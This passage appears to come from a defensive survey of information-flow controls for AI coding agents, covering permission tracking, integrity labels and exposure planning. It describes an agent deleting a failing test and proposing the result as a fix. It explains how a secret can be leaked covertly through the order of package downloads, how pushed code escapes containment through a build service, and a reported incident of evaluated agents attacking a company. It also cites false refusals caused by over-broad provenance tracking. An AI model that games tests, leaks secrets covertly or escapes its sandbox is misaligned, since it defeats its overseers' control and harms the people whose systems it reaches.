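An open-ended task tends to involve many sources. Suppose each author has an independent 90% chance of being allowed to take the action that the agent needs. After the agent reads data from ten authors, the chance that it may still take the action is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. After twenty, it is 12%. Real permissions are less independent, but one author without push access can be enough to block a push.

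Poor records make the problem worse. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared ways of recording influence in 351 invented cases, of which 208 had a secure way to finish the task. When the system counted everyone who might have written a source, it considered 8.62 principals on average and wrongly refused 35 of the 208 tasks. When it used authenticated records of who had contributed, it considered 3.08 and refused none. A system that checked only the person making the request also refused none, but it allowed a violation in all 48 vulnerable cases.

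In the 1970s, Biba described a rule under which a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. LOMAC, which brought the rule to ordinary operating systems in 2000, had the same conflict between safety and usefulness.

Reordering the work can help. If the user wants the agent to publish a finished release and also look at a stranger's bug report, the agent should publish first. It could also give the report to a separate agent, if the release doesn't depend on the answer. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. It works best when the agent knows beforehand what it will have to read, which it often doesn't. It also can't help when a single action needs both sources, such as fixing the bug the stranger reported.

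The fix can become part of a release only if the stranger is removed from the list of influences. Resetting the list after each request would be unsafe, because the patch still contains whatever the stranger's report led the agent to write. A review program could remove the stranger, much as it relabels the agent's files in the assured pipeline. The paper leaves open when a system may safely shorten the list. If a person must approve each change, the agent can accomplish only as much as that person can review.

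### Harm within permitted flows

None of these rules prevents a principal from misusing authority they already have. A colleague with permission to push could write a bug report that leads the agent to push a back door. Conflux would allow it, because the colleague and the user both have that permission. An agent can also cause harm without outside influence, for example by deleting the failing test and proposing the result as a fix. The assured pipeline would send that change to the review program, and catching it would depend on the review.

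Covert channels also remain. In Prompt Flow Integrity, the trusted agent specifies the format of the untrusted agent's answer, and the field names it chooses can reveal private information. Kim and colleagues consider this risk minor because no untrusted text influences the names. Conflux does not cover leaks through timing, error messages or the order of outputs. An agent that has read a secret could reveal one bit of it by choosing which of two harmless packages to download first. With 256 such choices, it could transmit a 256-bit key to whoever runs the package index. To stop this, a rule would have to block every action that an outsider could observe after the agent reads the secret.

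A permitted service may also reach places that the agent can't. Many teams have a build service that automatically runs the code on each new branch, using its own network access and credentials. The coding agent might have no network access apart from the push helper, yet a program it pushes could connect to any server from the build machine. SELinux's labels stay on the workstation, and SEAgent's graph ends at the call to the push tool. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so an agent's effects can extend well beyond the environment meant to contain it. The team can have the build service run the agent's branches without credentials or outside network access until somebody has reviewed them. It would also have to find every other service that acts on the agent's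 output and restrict it in the same way.
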